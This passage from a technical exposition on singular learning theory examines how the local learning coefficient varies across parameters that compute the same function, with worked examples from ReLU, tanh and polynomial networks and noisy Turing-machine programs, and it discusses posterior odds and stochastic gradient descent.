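Each unit in one network has the negated input weights and bias of a unit in the other. By the identity, the three pairs of units differ by x₁ + x₂ − 2, −x₁ − 1 and −x₂ − 1. These differences add up to −4, and the difference between the output biases cancels this sum. At the origin, for example, both networks output −6.

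The flip leaves the function unchanged because the three units' incoming weights, multiplied by their outgoing weights, add up to zero. At a nearby parameter the sum is generally not zero, so flipping the units changes the function by a linear term. The invariance theorem therefore does not cover this flip, but λ is still the same for the two networks. Each network has 13 weights and biases, and rescaling the units gives three directions that do not change the function. If the inputs fill the square between −3 and 3, the other ten directions change the output independently to first order, so K behaves like a sum of ten squares and λ = 5 at both parameters.

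The pair is also a counterexample to an earlier result. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling hidden symmetries, and give geometric conditions that were supposed to rule them out. Ramakrishnan's example meets those conditions but still has a hidden symmetry. However, Ramakrishnan also proves that the parameters with only permuted and rescaled copies in their fibre are dense, so one lies arbitrarily close to any parameter.

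### Deeper networks

With a second hidden layer, one layer can hide what another does. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe the fibres of almost all parameters in networks with two hidden layers, where the first has at least two units and no more units than there are inputs. They prove that a typical parameter has a hidden symmetry exactly when at least one of these holds:

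- Some unit in the second layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is always off.
- Some unit in the second layer has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on and acts linearly.
- One first-layer unit has positive weights to every second-layer unit, while all other weights into the second layer and all its biases are negative.

In the last case, a second-layer unit switches on only when the output of the first-layer unit with positive weights is already well above zero, so the first-layer unit's kink never appears in the network's output. Raising that unit's bias by a small amount t doesn't change the output if we lower each second-layer bias by t times the connecting weight. K then depends on one fewer coordinate, which lowers the upper bound on λ by 1/2.

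The criterion involves only signs, so the frequency of hidden symmetries is easy to estimate. If both hidden layers have ten units and the parameters are drawn uniformly from a ball around the origin, Gegenfurtner and colleagues' bounds imply that between 99.0% and 99.5% of parameters have no hidden symmetries. With two units per layer, the range is 37.5% to 76.6%.

In 2023, Grigsby and colleagues found hidden symmetries to be much more common in deeper networks at random initialisation. They drew 5,000 sets of weights for each architecture and estimated functional dimension from the gradients at randomly sampled inputs. The table gives the share of sets that reached the maximum functional dimension, for networks with as many inputs as units in each hidden layer.

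| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

These shares may be too low, because the sampled inputs can miss a region where some weight matters. This is less of a problem for the LLC, since K also doesn't depend on inputs absent from the data. Even reaching the maximum rules out only continuous hidden symmetries. Both of Ramakrishnan's networks reach it, with ten independent directions each.

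The 2023 paper describes several ways depth can create free directions, besides units that are always off. For example, if two units in consecutive layers are never on for the same input, the weight between them has no effect and adds nothing to λ. A later ReLU can also flatten a region where earlier layers built several straight pieces, much as the output ReLU hides a unit at Q. The experiments did not show which mechanism dominates, and they covered only untrained networks.

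## How does the coefficient vary over all the parameters that compute one function?

The LLC is constant near most points of a fibre. At special points, such as where two pieces of the fibre cross, it can be lower than at nearby points, but never higher. The smallest value on the fibre is the learning coefficient of the function in that architecture.

Except where stated otherwise, K is analytic here and is zero exactly on the fibre, as for tanh networks whose inputs fill a region.

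### Why λ can drop but not jump up

Let w be a point of the fibre, and let B be a ball around w that is small enough for the volume law at w to hold in it. Let w′ be another point of the fibre inside B. A small enough ball around w′ lies entirely inside B, so it never contains more low-loss volume than B does. Its volume therefore cannot shrink more slowly as ε goes to 0, which means that

λ(w) ≤ λ(w′), and if the two are equal, m(w) ≥ m(w′).

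This property is called semicontinuity. The proof uses nothing except the volume law, so it also covers ReLU networks wherever the law holds.

### Finitely many values, and the smallest of them

If the fibre is compact, meaning closed and bounded, λ takes only finitely many values on it. The steps come from a proof by Lin about the effect of the prior:

1. By Hironaka's theorem, finitely many coordinate charts cover a neighbourhood of any point w, and in each chart both K and the volume factor are products of powers, times a factor that is never zero.
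2. A coordinate that appears with power k in K and power h in the volume factor contributes the candidate (h + 1)/k.
3. At any point near w, λ is the smallest candidate among the coordinates that vanish there. The list of candidates is finite, so λ has finitely many values near w.
4. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover a compact fibre.

λ is therefore constant near most points. Any patch of the fibre contains a point where λ is largest for that patch. Nearby points cannot have a lower value, by semicontinuity, or a higher one, so λ is constant near that point.

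If the parameter space is not compact, the coefficient may have no smallest value. For example, there is an analytic K of one parameter with a zero of order 2n at every positive whole number n, so its coefficients are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. This cannot happen with a polynomial K, because finitely many charts cover its whole parameter space.

Lin also proves that the learning coefficient over a compact region is the minimum of the local ones. Because the region is compact, finitely many small balls cover the fibre. Outside them K stays above some positive constant, so for small ε every low-loss parameter is in one of the balls. The total low-loss volume is at least the low-loss volume in any one ball and at most the sum over all of them, so the ball whose low-loss volume shrinks most slowly determines the exponent. No point of the fibre can have a lower λ than the whole region, because the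 low-loss volume around it is part of the total.

The boundary of the allowed parameter region can affect the coefficient. In an example from Lin, the loss xy² has λ = 2/3 at the origin if the allowed parameters satisfy 0 ≤ x ≤ y, and λ = 1/2 if they satisfy 0 ≤ y ≤ x. Cutting away part of a neighbourhood never lowers λ, because it removes volume. Graziani points out that networks with rescaling symmetries always have this complication, because their fibres are unbounded and reach the boundary of any compact region.

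Furman and Lau compared LLC estimates at randomly chosen perfect fits of deep linear networks with the known learning coefficients. They expected the true LLC at such a fit to be close to the known coefficient but were not certain. The two are exactly equal if every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Let the network have N inputs and M outputs, and let r be its smallest layer width. The product of its weight matrices then has rank r, the highest possible. At every parameter with this product, changing only the first and last matrices can produce every first-order change in the product that keeps its rank at r. The Jacobian rank is therefore r(N + M − r) on the whole fibre, and λ is half of that. With ten inputs, ten outputs and a smallest width of five, λ = 37.5.

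### The twelve lines of a tanh fibre

The fibre is more varied when two tanh units with one input and no biases compute 2·tanh(3x), which needs only one unit. It consists of twelve straight lines in the four-dimensional parameter space, four for each of the three kinds of spare unit.

The four lines with a zero outgoing weight and the four duplicate lines form a closed ring. The two kinds alternate around the ring, and each line crosses its two neighbours. The four lines with a zero incoming weight lie outside the ring, and each crosses one of the zero-outgoing lines. This makes twelve crossing points in all. The calculations for a single spare unit give the values:

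| Part of the fibre | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-outgoing lines, away from crossings | 3/2 | 1 |
| Zero-incoming lines, away from crossings | 3/2 | 1 |
| Duplicate lines, including their crossings | 5/4 | 1 |
| Crossings of zero-outgoing and zero-incoming lines | 3/2 | 2 |

Consider the line where the first unit is fixed at (2, 3), written as (outgoing weight, incoming weight), and the second is (0, t). For most values of t, λ is 3/2 and m is 1. At t = 3 and t = −3, the line crosses a duplicate line and λ drops to 5/4. At t = 0, it crosses a zero-incoming line, where λ stays at 3/2 but m rises to 2.

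The learning coefficient is 5/4, the value on the duplicate lines. These lines make up about 41% of the fibre's length in a large box centred on the origin, so a point chosen at random by length is more likely to have λ = 3/2. A point chosen at random from the low-loss volume is increasingly likely to be near the duplicate lines as the loss tolerance shrinks, because λ is lower there.

### Equal coefficients without a symmetry

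Changing the second unit from (0, 5) to (0, 7) leaves λ at 3/2, but no symmetry of the network makes this change. The only symmetries of tanh networks are permutations and sign flips, and neither can turn an incoming weight of 5 into 7.

The two points are still related in a weaker sense. Around each of them the fibre is a single line, and K rises quadratically in the other three directions. The Morse–Bott lemma therefore gives coordinates near each point in which K is exactly u₁² + u₂² + u₃². Matching these coordinates gives a smooth, invertible map from one neighbourhood to the other that preserves K, which is all the invariance theorem requires. The map does not preserve the function away from the fibre, because a small outgoing weight v adds v·tanh(5x) to the output near one point and v·tanh(7x) near the other.

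Two points can have the same λ and m even if no continuous invertible map between their neighbourhoods preserves K. For example, the pair (1, 3), (1, 3) and the pair (2, 3), (0, 3) lie on the same duplicate line, and both have λ = 5/4 and m = 1. The fibre is a single line near the first point and two crossing lines near the second, so such a map would have to turn a line into a cross, which is impossible.

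### Two values on one flat piece

In the two-unit network, λ changes along a line only at isolated points. With more units, it can also differ between whole regions of the same flat piece of the fibre.

Suppose four units compute 2·tanh(3x), all with incoming weight 3. Their outgoing weights can be any four numbers that add up to 2, so these parameters form a three-dimensional flat piece. If all four outgoing weights are 1/2, then λ = 7/4, which is the value for any four copies with positive outgoing weights. If they are 1, 1, 1 and −1, then λ = 5/3.

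The difference comes from the negative weight, which lets second-order effects cancel. Change the four incoming weights by 2δ, 2δ, −δ and 3δ, and weight each effect by the unit's outgoing weight:

- First order: 2 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 0.
- Second order: 4 + 4 + 1 − 9 = 0.
- Third order: 8 + 8 − 1 − 27 = −12.

The output therefore changes only at third order, and K grows as δ⁶. When all the outgoing weights are positive, the second-order effect is a sum of positive terms, so K grows as δ⁴ in every direction with no first-order effect.

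A rough volume calculation gives the exponent. The incoming weights can change in three independent ways without a first-order effect. Let ρ be the size of such a change.

1. Near the directions in which the second-order effect cancels, K is below ε if ρ is smaller than about ε^(1/6) and the remaining second-order effect is smaller than about √ε.
2. Among changes of size ρ, the second condition selects a fraction of about √ε/ρ².
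3. The volume is therefore about the integral of ρ² · √ε/ρ² from 0 to ε^(1/6), which is ε^(1/2 + 1/6) = ε^(2/3).

With positive outgoing weights, the corresponding volume is only ε^(3/4). In both cases, the total outgoing weight and the first-order effect add 1 to the exponent. This gives λ ≤ 5/3 for the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. λ cannot be lower, because 5/3 is the learning coefficient for this function and architecture.

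Along the straight line from four outgoing weights of 1/2 to the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, λ is 7/4 until the fourth weight reaches zero, then 5/3 from that point on. Because λ is lower semicontinuous, the point where the fourth weight is zero must have the lower of the two values.

Lin conjectured that if one region of constant λ and m touches the closure of another, it lies entirely inside that closure. A single tanh unit with two inputs is a counterexample when the true function is zero. In this case, K behaves like v²|u|², where v is the outgoing weight and u is the vector of incoming weights. On the whole plane v = 0, including the origin, λ = 1/2 and m = 1. On the line u = 0, except at the origin, λ = 1. The plane touches the closure of each half of that line at the origin but does not lie inside it.

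The same example contradicts the second part of the conjecture, that the lowest degree in the power series of K is constant on each region. On the plane v = 0, this degree is 4 at the origin and 2 everywhere else, although λ is the same at all these points.

### A polynomial fibre in unrelated parts

A tanh fibre with spare units is connected, but the fibre of a polynomial network can consist of separate parts that no symmetry connects, even if no unit is dead or duplicated. Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, works out a case with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and two outputs. The hidden units square their inputs, and the network has no biases. It computes the pair

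(x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)².

The identity (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + (2xy)², which also generates Pythagorean triples, lets the network reach this pair in several ways:

| Squared in the first hidden layer | Squared in the second hidden layer | How the outputs combine the second layer's squares |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | x² + y² and x² − y² | Each output is one of the squares |
| x + y and x − y | x² + y² and 2xy | The first square, and the first minus the second |
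| x + iy and x − iy | x² − y² and xy | The first plus four times the second, and the first |

Graziani proves that, up to permuting and rescaling units, these three are the only parameters that compute this function. The fibre therefore consists of three orbits, each containing all the parameters that these symmetries produce from one of the three. The third orbit requires complex weights, so networks with real weights lie only in the other two.

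Each hidden unit has one rescaling direction, so the Jacobian rank is at most d, the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Here d = 12 − 4 = 8, and the rank is 8 at every parameter in the fibre. A later note by Graziani proves that if every real parameter in a fibre has rank d, the learning coefficient λ is d/2 with multiplicity 1. So λ = 4 here, the same as for a typical function of this network, although the fibre has several unrelated orbits.

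No symmetry connects the two real orbits. If a smooth map took a parameter in one orbit to a parameter in the other and preserved the function at all nearby parameters, small changes to the weights would produce the same set of first-order changes in the function at both. But Graziani shows that the eight independent changes at one parameter and the eight at the other together span at least nine dimensions, so the two sets differ.

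Graziani constructs similar triples of parameters in wider and deeper networks and checks 19 architectures by exact computation. When all layers have width 7, d = 133, and the first-order changes at the three parameters together span 160 dimensions. The LLC is still d/2 = 66.5 at each of the two real parameters. For most of these networks the rest of the real fibre is unknown, so the learning coefficient is known only to be at most d/2.

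### What a small neighbourhood cannot show

The functions computed by networks near one real orbit form a smooth eight-dimensional sheet in function space, and those computed by networks near the other orbit form a different one. The two sheets meet at the shared function but extend in different directions. The LLC at a parameter depends only on a small ball around that parameter, and the networks in that ball compute functions on only one of the sheets.

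A curve in the plane shows the same effect with one parameter. Let the model's output be the point (t² − 1, t³ − t). Both t = 1 and t = −1 give the origin, where the curve crosses itself. If the true output is the origin,

K = ½(t² − 1)²(1 + t²).

Near t = 1 this behaves like (t − 1)², and near t = −1 like (t + 1)², so λ = 1/2 at both points, as it is everywhere else on the curve. Adding the volumes around t = 1 and t = −1 doubles the total without changing the exponent. The minimum over the fibre doesn't reveal the crossing either, because it depends only on the two values of λ and not on the directions in which the curve passes through the origin.

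The curve (t², t³) has a sharp point at the origin instead of a crossing. Near the origin, the loss is K = ½(t⁴ + t⁶), so λ = 1/4. This singularity can be detected from a single parameter value, because the derivative of the output is zero at t = 0.

The same distinction holds for polynomial networks. If a real parameter has no spare units and all its weight matrices have the highest possible rank, but its Jacobian rank r is below d, Graziani proves that

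λ ≤ (d + r)/4,

which is less than d/2. A drop in rank therefore always lowers λ, whereas the meeting of two sheets alone does not.

λ also misses sheets whose parameters run off to infinity. For example, a network with two cubic units can compute

((x + ty)³ − x³)/t = 3x²y + 3txy² + t²y³

for any t other than zero. As t goes to 0, the function approaches 3x²y, but the outgoing weights, 1/t and −1/t, leave every bounded region. If such a family approaches a function that the network can also compute with ordinary weights, the LLC at those weights does not reflect it.

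Conversely, λ can drop at a function where the space of functions has no singularity. The network b(ax)² can compute exactly the functions cx², which form a straight line, so the space is smooth at c = 0. Yet the learning coefficient is 1/4 for the zero function and 1/2 for all the others.

Some architectures rule out unrelated orbits like those in the squaring example. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, its units raise their inputs to a power of at least 3, and no layer is wider than the one before it. Graziani proves that two parameters with no spare units and full-rank weight matrices compute the same function only if permuting and rescaling units turns one into the other. The Jacobian also has rank d at every such parameter. For example, with three inputs, three hidden units and two outputs, λ = (15 − 3)/2 = 6 at all of these parameters.

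## Do two algorithms for the same function have different coefficients?

Two programs can give the same outputs and still have different LLCs. A program has an LLC only if its code has neighbours in a continuous space. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, built such a space by letting a universal Turing machine, which runs other machines from their codes, misread those codes. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, showed how the loss near a correct program depends on which misreadings change its output.

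### Noisy codes

A Turing machine has a tape, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a state. Its code is a table with one row for each pair of symbol and state. Each row lists the symbol to write, the new state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays.

Both papers use a small problem called detectA, which is to decide whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. A machine starts in the state "reject" with its head on the first letter, and its output is its state after a fixed number of steps. In the examples here, it runs for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters, all equally likely. The table shows two machines that solve the problem. Machine 0 was written by hand, and a sampling algorithm found Machine 1.

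| Symbol and state | Machine 0 | Machine 1 |
|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | blank, reject, stay | B, reject, right |
| blank, accept | blank, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A, reject | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| A, accept | A, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |
| B, reject | B, reject, right | blank, reject, right |
| B, accept | B, accept, stay | blank, accept, left |

A noisy code assigns a probability to every possible misreading. Each row allows five errors: two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves. The six rows give 30 parameters, which are all zero at the exact code. The universal machine draws a fresh sample every time it uses an entry, so it can read the same entry correctly one time and wrongly the next.

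Let p(x, w) be the probability that the noisy code w gives the wrong output on input x. Murfet and Troiani show that near a correct machine, K behaves like

H(w) = E[p(x, w)²], averaged over the inputs.

The later version adds the same small amount of random noise to the outputs of the model and the true function. Without that noise, K would be the average of −log(1 − p), which is proportional to p for small p, and every LLC would double. The 2021 paper's upper bounds on λ assume that K rises quadratically, but that paper does not add the noise, so the bounds are justified only in the later version.

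### Error syndromes and influence functions

An error syndrome records which readings went wrong and how. The influence function g_i(x) counts the syndromes that consist of a single error of type i and change the output on input x. The count can exceed 1 because the universal machine uses each entry several times.

At each step, the universal machine goes through the rows in order and copies the instruction from each row that matches the current symbol and state. A later match overwrites an earlier one, and if no row matches, the state stays the same. In the second step, every comparison uses its own readings of the instructions from the first step.

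Take Machine 0 on the input BA. After one step, its head should be on the A, in state "reject". Suppose one of the readings of row (B, reject) says "stay" instead of "right", so that one comparison sees a B instead of the A:

- In the comparison with row (A, reject), the row no longer matches, and the machine remains in "reject".
- In the comparison with row (B, reject), the row matches by mistake and overwrites "accept" with "reject".
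- In the other four comparisons, the error has no effect.

So this error has influence 2 on BA.

For small error probabilities w_i, p(x, w) is approximately the sum of g_i(x)·w_i. Squaring and averaging gives the Hessian of H:

∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = 2 E[g_i(x)·g_j(x)].

The Hessian's rank is the number of linearly independent influence functions, so the Hessian is degenerate if the effect of one error on all inputs is a linear combination of the effects of others.

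Murfet and Troiani computed all 30 influence functions for Machine 0. For 24 of them, the value is zero on every input. The other six are:

| Error in Machine 0 | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (blank, reject): accept for reject | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (A, reject): reject for accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (A, accept): reject for accept | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
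| (B, reject): accept for reject | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (B, reject): stay for right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (B, reject): left for right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the rows are multiples of one another, so the rank is 4, and the Hessian is flat in 26 of the 30 directions. Two of the flat directions raise the probability of one error while lowering that of another. Murfet and Troiani point out that these directions lead out of the space of noisy codes, because all the error probabilities are already zero at the exact code.

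The w's cannot be negative, which raises λ. On BA, the three proportional errors add w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ to the probability of a wrong output. This sum is small only when all three w's are small, so the errors contribute 3/2 to λ. If the w's could be negative, they could cancel, and the square of the sum would contribute only 1/2. The six errors together contribute 3, whereas half the rank is 2.

### Computing λ from combinations of errors

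Because nothing cancels, H behaves like a sum with one term for each combination of errors that changes an output. The term is the square of the product of the errors' probabilities. This leads to a rule for λ:

1. Give each type of error a cost of zero or more, so that every combination that changes an output costs at least 1 in total. An error that occurs twice in a combination counts twice.
2. λ is half the smallest possible sum of the costs over all types of error.

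To see why, assign each error a number c and let its probability be at most ε^(c/2). These noisy codes fill a volume of ε^(C/2), where C is the sum of the assigned numbers. Each product is at most √ε, so H is at most a constant times ε. The lowest C gives the largest such volume. If only one choice of numbers reaches this minimum, m = 1. If the choices that reach it form a line segment, m = 2.

Murfet and Troiani use the exponents in the power series of H to prove the corresponding upper bound on λ. The bound is exact here because the terms cannot cancel.

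For Machine 0, each of the six errors in the table changes an output by itself and must cost 1. Some of the other 24 errors can also change the output in combination. On input A, for example:

- The machine writes B instead of A, and the universal machine then reads "reject" instead of "accept" in row (B, accept). These two errors must cost at least 1 together.
- The machine writes a blank instead of A, and the universal machine reads "reject" instead of "accept" in row (blank, accept). The first error has to occur in two comparisons, because otherwise row (A, accept) still matches and restores "accept". If a is the cost of writing a blank and b the cost of the wrong state, then b + 2a ≥ 1.
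- Moving left instead of staying has the same effect, so its cost c satisfies b + 2c ≥ 1.

Averaging the last two conditions gives a + b + c ≥ 1, so the total weight is at least 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. We can achieve 8 by assigning weight 1 to each of the six errors and to each of the two wrong states in rows (blank, accept) and (B, accept). If none of these eight errors occurs, no other error can change the output. So λ = 4.

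### Three machines for one function

Murfet and Troiani compare Machines 0 and 1 in only one direction, the error that replaces "accept" with "reject" in row (A, reject). In both machines, a single error of this kind changes the output only on BA, so λ = 1/2 when no other errors are allowed. They do not compute either machine's full LLC, and none of their examples is a pair with different LLCs. The cost rule gives the full LLCs of both machines and an example of such a pair.

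Machine 1 has the same new states as Machine 0 and also moves right from (B, reject). Excluding the same eight errors therefore guarantees correct outputs, so λ is at most 4. It is exactly 4 because six errors each change an output on their own, and two further combinations of errors have no error in common.

The multiplicities differ, however. After reading an A at the start, Machine 1 moves left onto a blank. If the universal machine always reads that move correctly, it never reaches rows (A, accept) and (B, accept), so errors there don't matter. This gives a second way to guarantee correct outputs by excluding eight errors. Two flat 22-dimensional pieces of the fibre cross at Machine 1, and m = 2. At Machine 0, the optimal choice of weights is unique, and m = 1.

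A less direct program for the same six inputs has a higher λ. Call it the detour machine:

- If the first letter is A, it writes B over it, stays there and remains in "reject". It then reads the new B and switches to "accept".
- If the first letter is B, it leaves the B in place, switches to "accept" and moves right. It then switches back to "reject" if it finds a blank or a B, and stays in "accept" if it finds an A.

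Eleven errors can each change an output on their own: all five in row (A, reject), the wrong state and both wrong moves in row (B, reject), and the wrong states in the three "accept" rows. If none of these errors occurs, the output is correct. K therefore behaves like a sum of eleven squares, so λ = 11/2.

| Machine | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Machine 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Detour machine | 11/2 | 1 |

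Different algorithms for the same function can have different LLCs, but they don't have to. Machines 0 and 1 even lie on the same flat piece of the fibre, so one can change into the other through noisy codes that always give the correct output.

Earlier estimates could not settle whether two algorithms for the same function have different coefficients, because they were for the learning coefficient of the whole problem, not the LLCs of particular machines. Clift and colleagues sampled noisy codes for detectA with strings of up to ten letters and obtained values between 3.2 and 8.1, compared with 15 for a regular model with 30 parameters.

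### Structural Bayesianism

If the only candidates are exact codes, data cannot distinguish the three machines, because they assign the same probability to every output. Any preference among them has to come from the prior. With noisy codes, the posterior probability of a small neighbourhood around a correct machine is roughly proportional to

n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1)

for n examples. The ratio between Machine 0 and the detour machine grows as n^(3/2), which is a factor of a million at n = 10,000, apart from a constant. Machine 1 gains on Machine 0 only by a factor of log n, about 9 at the same n.

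Murfet and Troiani use the term structural Bayesianism for the view that Bayesian inference can favour one internal structure over another even when both make the same predictions. They caution that lower-order terms in the free energy may also matter, particularly for programs. The preference also depends on the kind of noise, because inference favours programs whose outputs are robust to the misreadings that the model allows.

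Some structure affects the Hessian but not λ. Suppose a program first sorts its inputs into two groups and then handles each group on a separate path. An error on one path cannot affect inputs on the other, so if errors i and j are on different paths, g_i(x)·g_j(x) is zero on every input. The Hessian therefore has a block of zeros for pairs of errors on different paths. Machine 0 has a small version of this pattern. The error in row (A, accept) matters only for strings that begin with A, and the other five influential errors matter only for strings that begin with B.

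λ does not reveal this separation. The cost rule depends on whether a combination of errors changes the output on any input, but not on which input that is.

### Error correction and program length

Short programs do tend to have low LLCs, because errors in rows that a program never uses cost nothing. If the code allows N symbols and M states but a correct machine uses only N′ and M′ of them, Clift and colleagues' bound is

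λ ≤ ½·M′N′(M + N).

The local learning coefficient λ has been related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a task, but λ also depends on how the program uses its symbols and states.

*Simple versus short* (2024), a forum post that grew into *Programs as Singularities*, argues that a preference for low λ is not just a preference for short descriptions. Its example is run-time error correction. If a program still gives the right output after up to s misreadings of one entry, the loss in the direction of that error starts at order 2(s + 1), which lowers λ.

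Murfet and Troiani extend this to many entries. If a program corrects every combination of up to s errors from a set of k types, and no other errors are allowed, then

λ ≤ k/(2(s + 1)).

They restrict the set because no program can correct every error. Misreading the last new state changes the output, and no step remains to repair it. For Machine 0, the 24 errors with zero influence form such a set with s = 1, so λ is at most 6 when only these errors can occur. The cost rule gives the exact value, 1.

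A simplified calculation shows how redundancy could make a longer program less complex by this measure. Suppose that any one of 100 types of error would change a program's output, so λ = 50. Now let a longer program run the same instructions three times and take a majority vote. If the vote is always read correctly and a faulty run cannot affect the others, at least two runs must go wrong to change the output. Each type of error then contributes half as much to λ, which falls to 25. Even if the vote adds 40 types of error that can each change the output alone, λ is only 45.

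Storing three separate copies of the instructions would not help, because the reduction in λ comes from reusing the same ones. Three copies would have 300 types of error contributing 1/2 each, and λ would rise to 75 even with a perfect vote.

Murfet and Troiani call it an important open question whether error correction in an actual Turing machine can lower λ by more than its own instructions add. An error in one run might erase the input or the results of earlier runs, and the instructions that correct errors can themselves be misread. *Simple versus short* also leaves open whether neural network training favors error correction.

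### Dependence on the universal machine

Murfet and Troiani say that a Turing machine has no single natural geometry. Its LLC depends on the universal machine that runs it, because the universal machine determines how often each entry is used and what happens when an entry is misread. They give the example of a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running that part. The structure of the skipped part then has no effect on the geometry.

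For Kolmogorov complexity, changing the universal machine changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the task. Murfet and Troiani know of no such theorem for the geometry of programs, and say it is unclear how to even state one. They derive their noise model by writing the universal machine in linear logic, a formal system that tracks how often a calculation uses each input. Other ways of writing the same machine might give different LLCs.

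They defend their choice by arguing that each small change to a code corresponds to a definite disturbance of the running program, which is not true of every continuous space that contains the exact codes. But the type of disturbance affects the result. If a misreading lasted for the whole calculation instead of a single use, running the same instructions three times would repeat the same mistake each time. The majority vote would then correct nothing, and λ in the simplified example would stay at 50 even with a perfect vote.

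Murfet and Troiani fix the number of steps in advance. Allowing more steps can also change the LLC, even if the correct programs have already stopped, because an error can send a machine into a calculation that never ends.

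## What does the difference predict, and has it been measured?

Two networks that compute the same function have the same test error, whatever their LLCs are. The LLC λ affects how much posterior probability the region around each network holds and how well the networks in that region predict on average. Researchers have measured λ in many trained networks, but the networks they compared usually agreed only on the training data. The one direct comparison of identical functions with different LLCs used a model with two parameters.

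### Posterior odds

Let L_n(w) be the average of −log p(y | x, w) over n training examples. The posterior probability of a small ball B around w* is proportional to

Z_n(B) = ∫ exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over B and φ is the prior density. The local free energy is F_n(B) = −log Z_n(B), so a lower free energy means a higher probability. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, an early version of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply Watanabe's expansion to the ball:

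F_n(B) = n·L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The terms in λ and m come from the volume law. The factor exp(−nK) is close to 1 where K is far below 1/n and close to 0 where K is far above it, so the integral behaves like the low-loss volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). The expansion requires that no other perfect fit in the ball has a lower λ than w*, which is true for every small enough ball by semicontinuity.

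Two parameters on the same fibre have the same L_n on every dataset, so the loss terms cancel exactly. The posterior odds between disjoint neighbourhoods of the two are then

n^(λ₂ − λ₁) · (log n)^(m₁ − m₂),

up to a factor that stays bounded. For the tanh network with one spare unit, λ is 5/4 at a duplicated pair and 3/2 at a zero outgoing weight, both with m = 1. The odds in favour of the duplicated pair grow as n^(1/4), which is 10 at n = 10⁴ and 100 at n = 10⁸.

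If two networks have similar but unequal losses, their loss terms don't cancel exactly when we compare their free energies. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ changes the free energy by log n ≈ 12.2, which a difference of about 0.00006 in average loss is enough to offset.

The bounded factor can matter too. Lau and colleagues use the two-parameter loss

K = (x − 1)²(x² + y²)⁴,

which is zero on the line x = 1 and at the origin. λ is 1/2 on the line and 1/4 at the origin. Under a uniform prior, the integral of exp(−nK) is about 2.78·n^(−1/2) around the whole line and 2.85·n^(−1/4) around the origin. At n = 10⁴, a neighbourhood of a single point therefore has about ten times the posterior probability of a neighbourhood of an infinite line. If the noise in the data had ten times the standard deviation, K would be 100 times smaller and the odds would fall to about a third of that.

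### Prediction error around a network

A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of many parameters, weighted by their posterior probability. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, define the generalisation loss as the expected value of −log r for a new example, where r is the probability the averaged prediction gives that example. Furman and Lau state Watanabe's result that this loss exceeds its minimum by λ/n on average, to leading order, where λ is the learning coefficient. For the local posterior, λ is the LLC.

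The λ/n term comes from the increase in free energy when one example is added. The averaged probability of a new example is the ratio of Z after n + 1 examples to Z after n, so its loss is F_(n+1) − F_n. Adding the example raises n·L_n(w*) by L(w*) on average, where L is the expected loss on new data, and raises λ log n by about λ/n.

With 10,000 examples, the expected excess loss is 0.000125 around the duplicated pair and 0.00015 around the zero outgoing weight. The network at the centre of each neighbourhood computes the true function, so its excess loss is zero. The expected excess loss comes from the surrounding networks, which compute slightly different functions that the data have not ruled out. Someone who deploys only the central network therefore gets no benefit from a lower λ.

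### Does the prediction apply to real training?

Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not sample from the posterior. Lau and colleagues say theory has established the LLC's role only for Bayesian learning, although they suspect it also applies to SGD. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, likewise call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

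One reply is that SGD with a constant step size can approximate a sampler. Cullen and colleagues cite this approximation, but they treat which solution has higher posterior probability and when SGD moves between solutions as separate questions. They use λ for the first and measured training curves for the second.

The objection is stronger on a fibre. If the loss is the squared error and the labels contain no noise, a perfect fit has zero error on every training example. Every minibatch gradient is then zero, so SGD stops at the first point of the fibre it reaches, even if other points have a lower λ. It would keep moving if the labels were noisy.

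Weight decay can also favour a point that doesn't have the lowest λ. In the earlier example, two tanh units compute 2·tanh(3x), with each unit written as (outgoing weight, incoming weight). The smallest sum of squared weights on the fibre is 13, at (2, 3), (0, 0), where λ = 3/2. The duplicated pair (1, 3), (1, 3) has a lower λ of 5/4 but a larger sum of 20.

An experiment by Lau and colleagues suggests that the choice of optimiser affects λ. They trained a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters on images of handwritten digits, 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, which is designed to minimise an approximation of the local free energy. The estimated LLCs were around 1,000 for both optimisers, but lower for entropy-SGD. So ordinary SGD does not find the lowest λ available. But the trained networks computed different functions, so this result does not show which points of a single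 fibre an optimiser tends to reach.

Another objection is that the formulas describe the limit of large n. Under a standard Gaussian prior, (2, 3), (0, 0) has about 33 times the density of the duplicated pair, and a multiplicity of 2 instead of 1. The odds in favour of the duplicated pair are therefore about n^(1/4)/(33 log n), ignoring other constants, and reach 1 only when n is near 700 billion.

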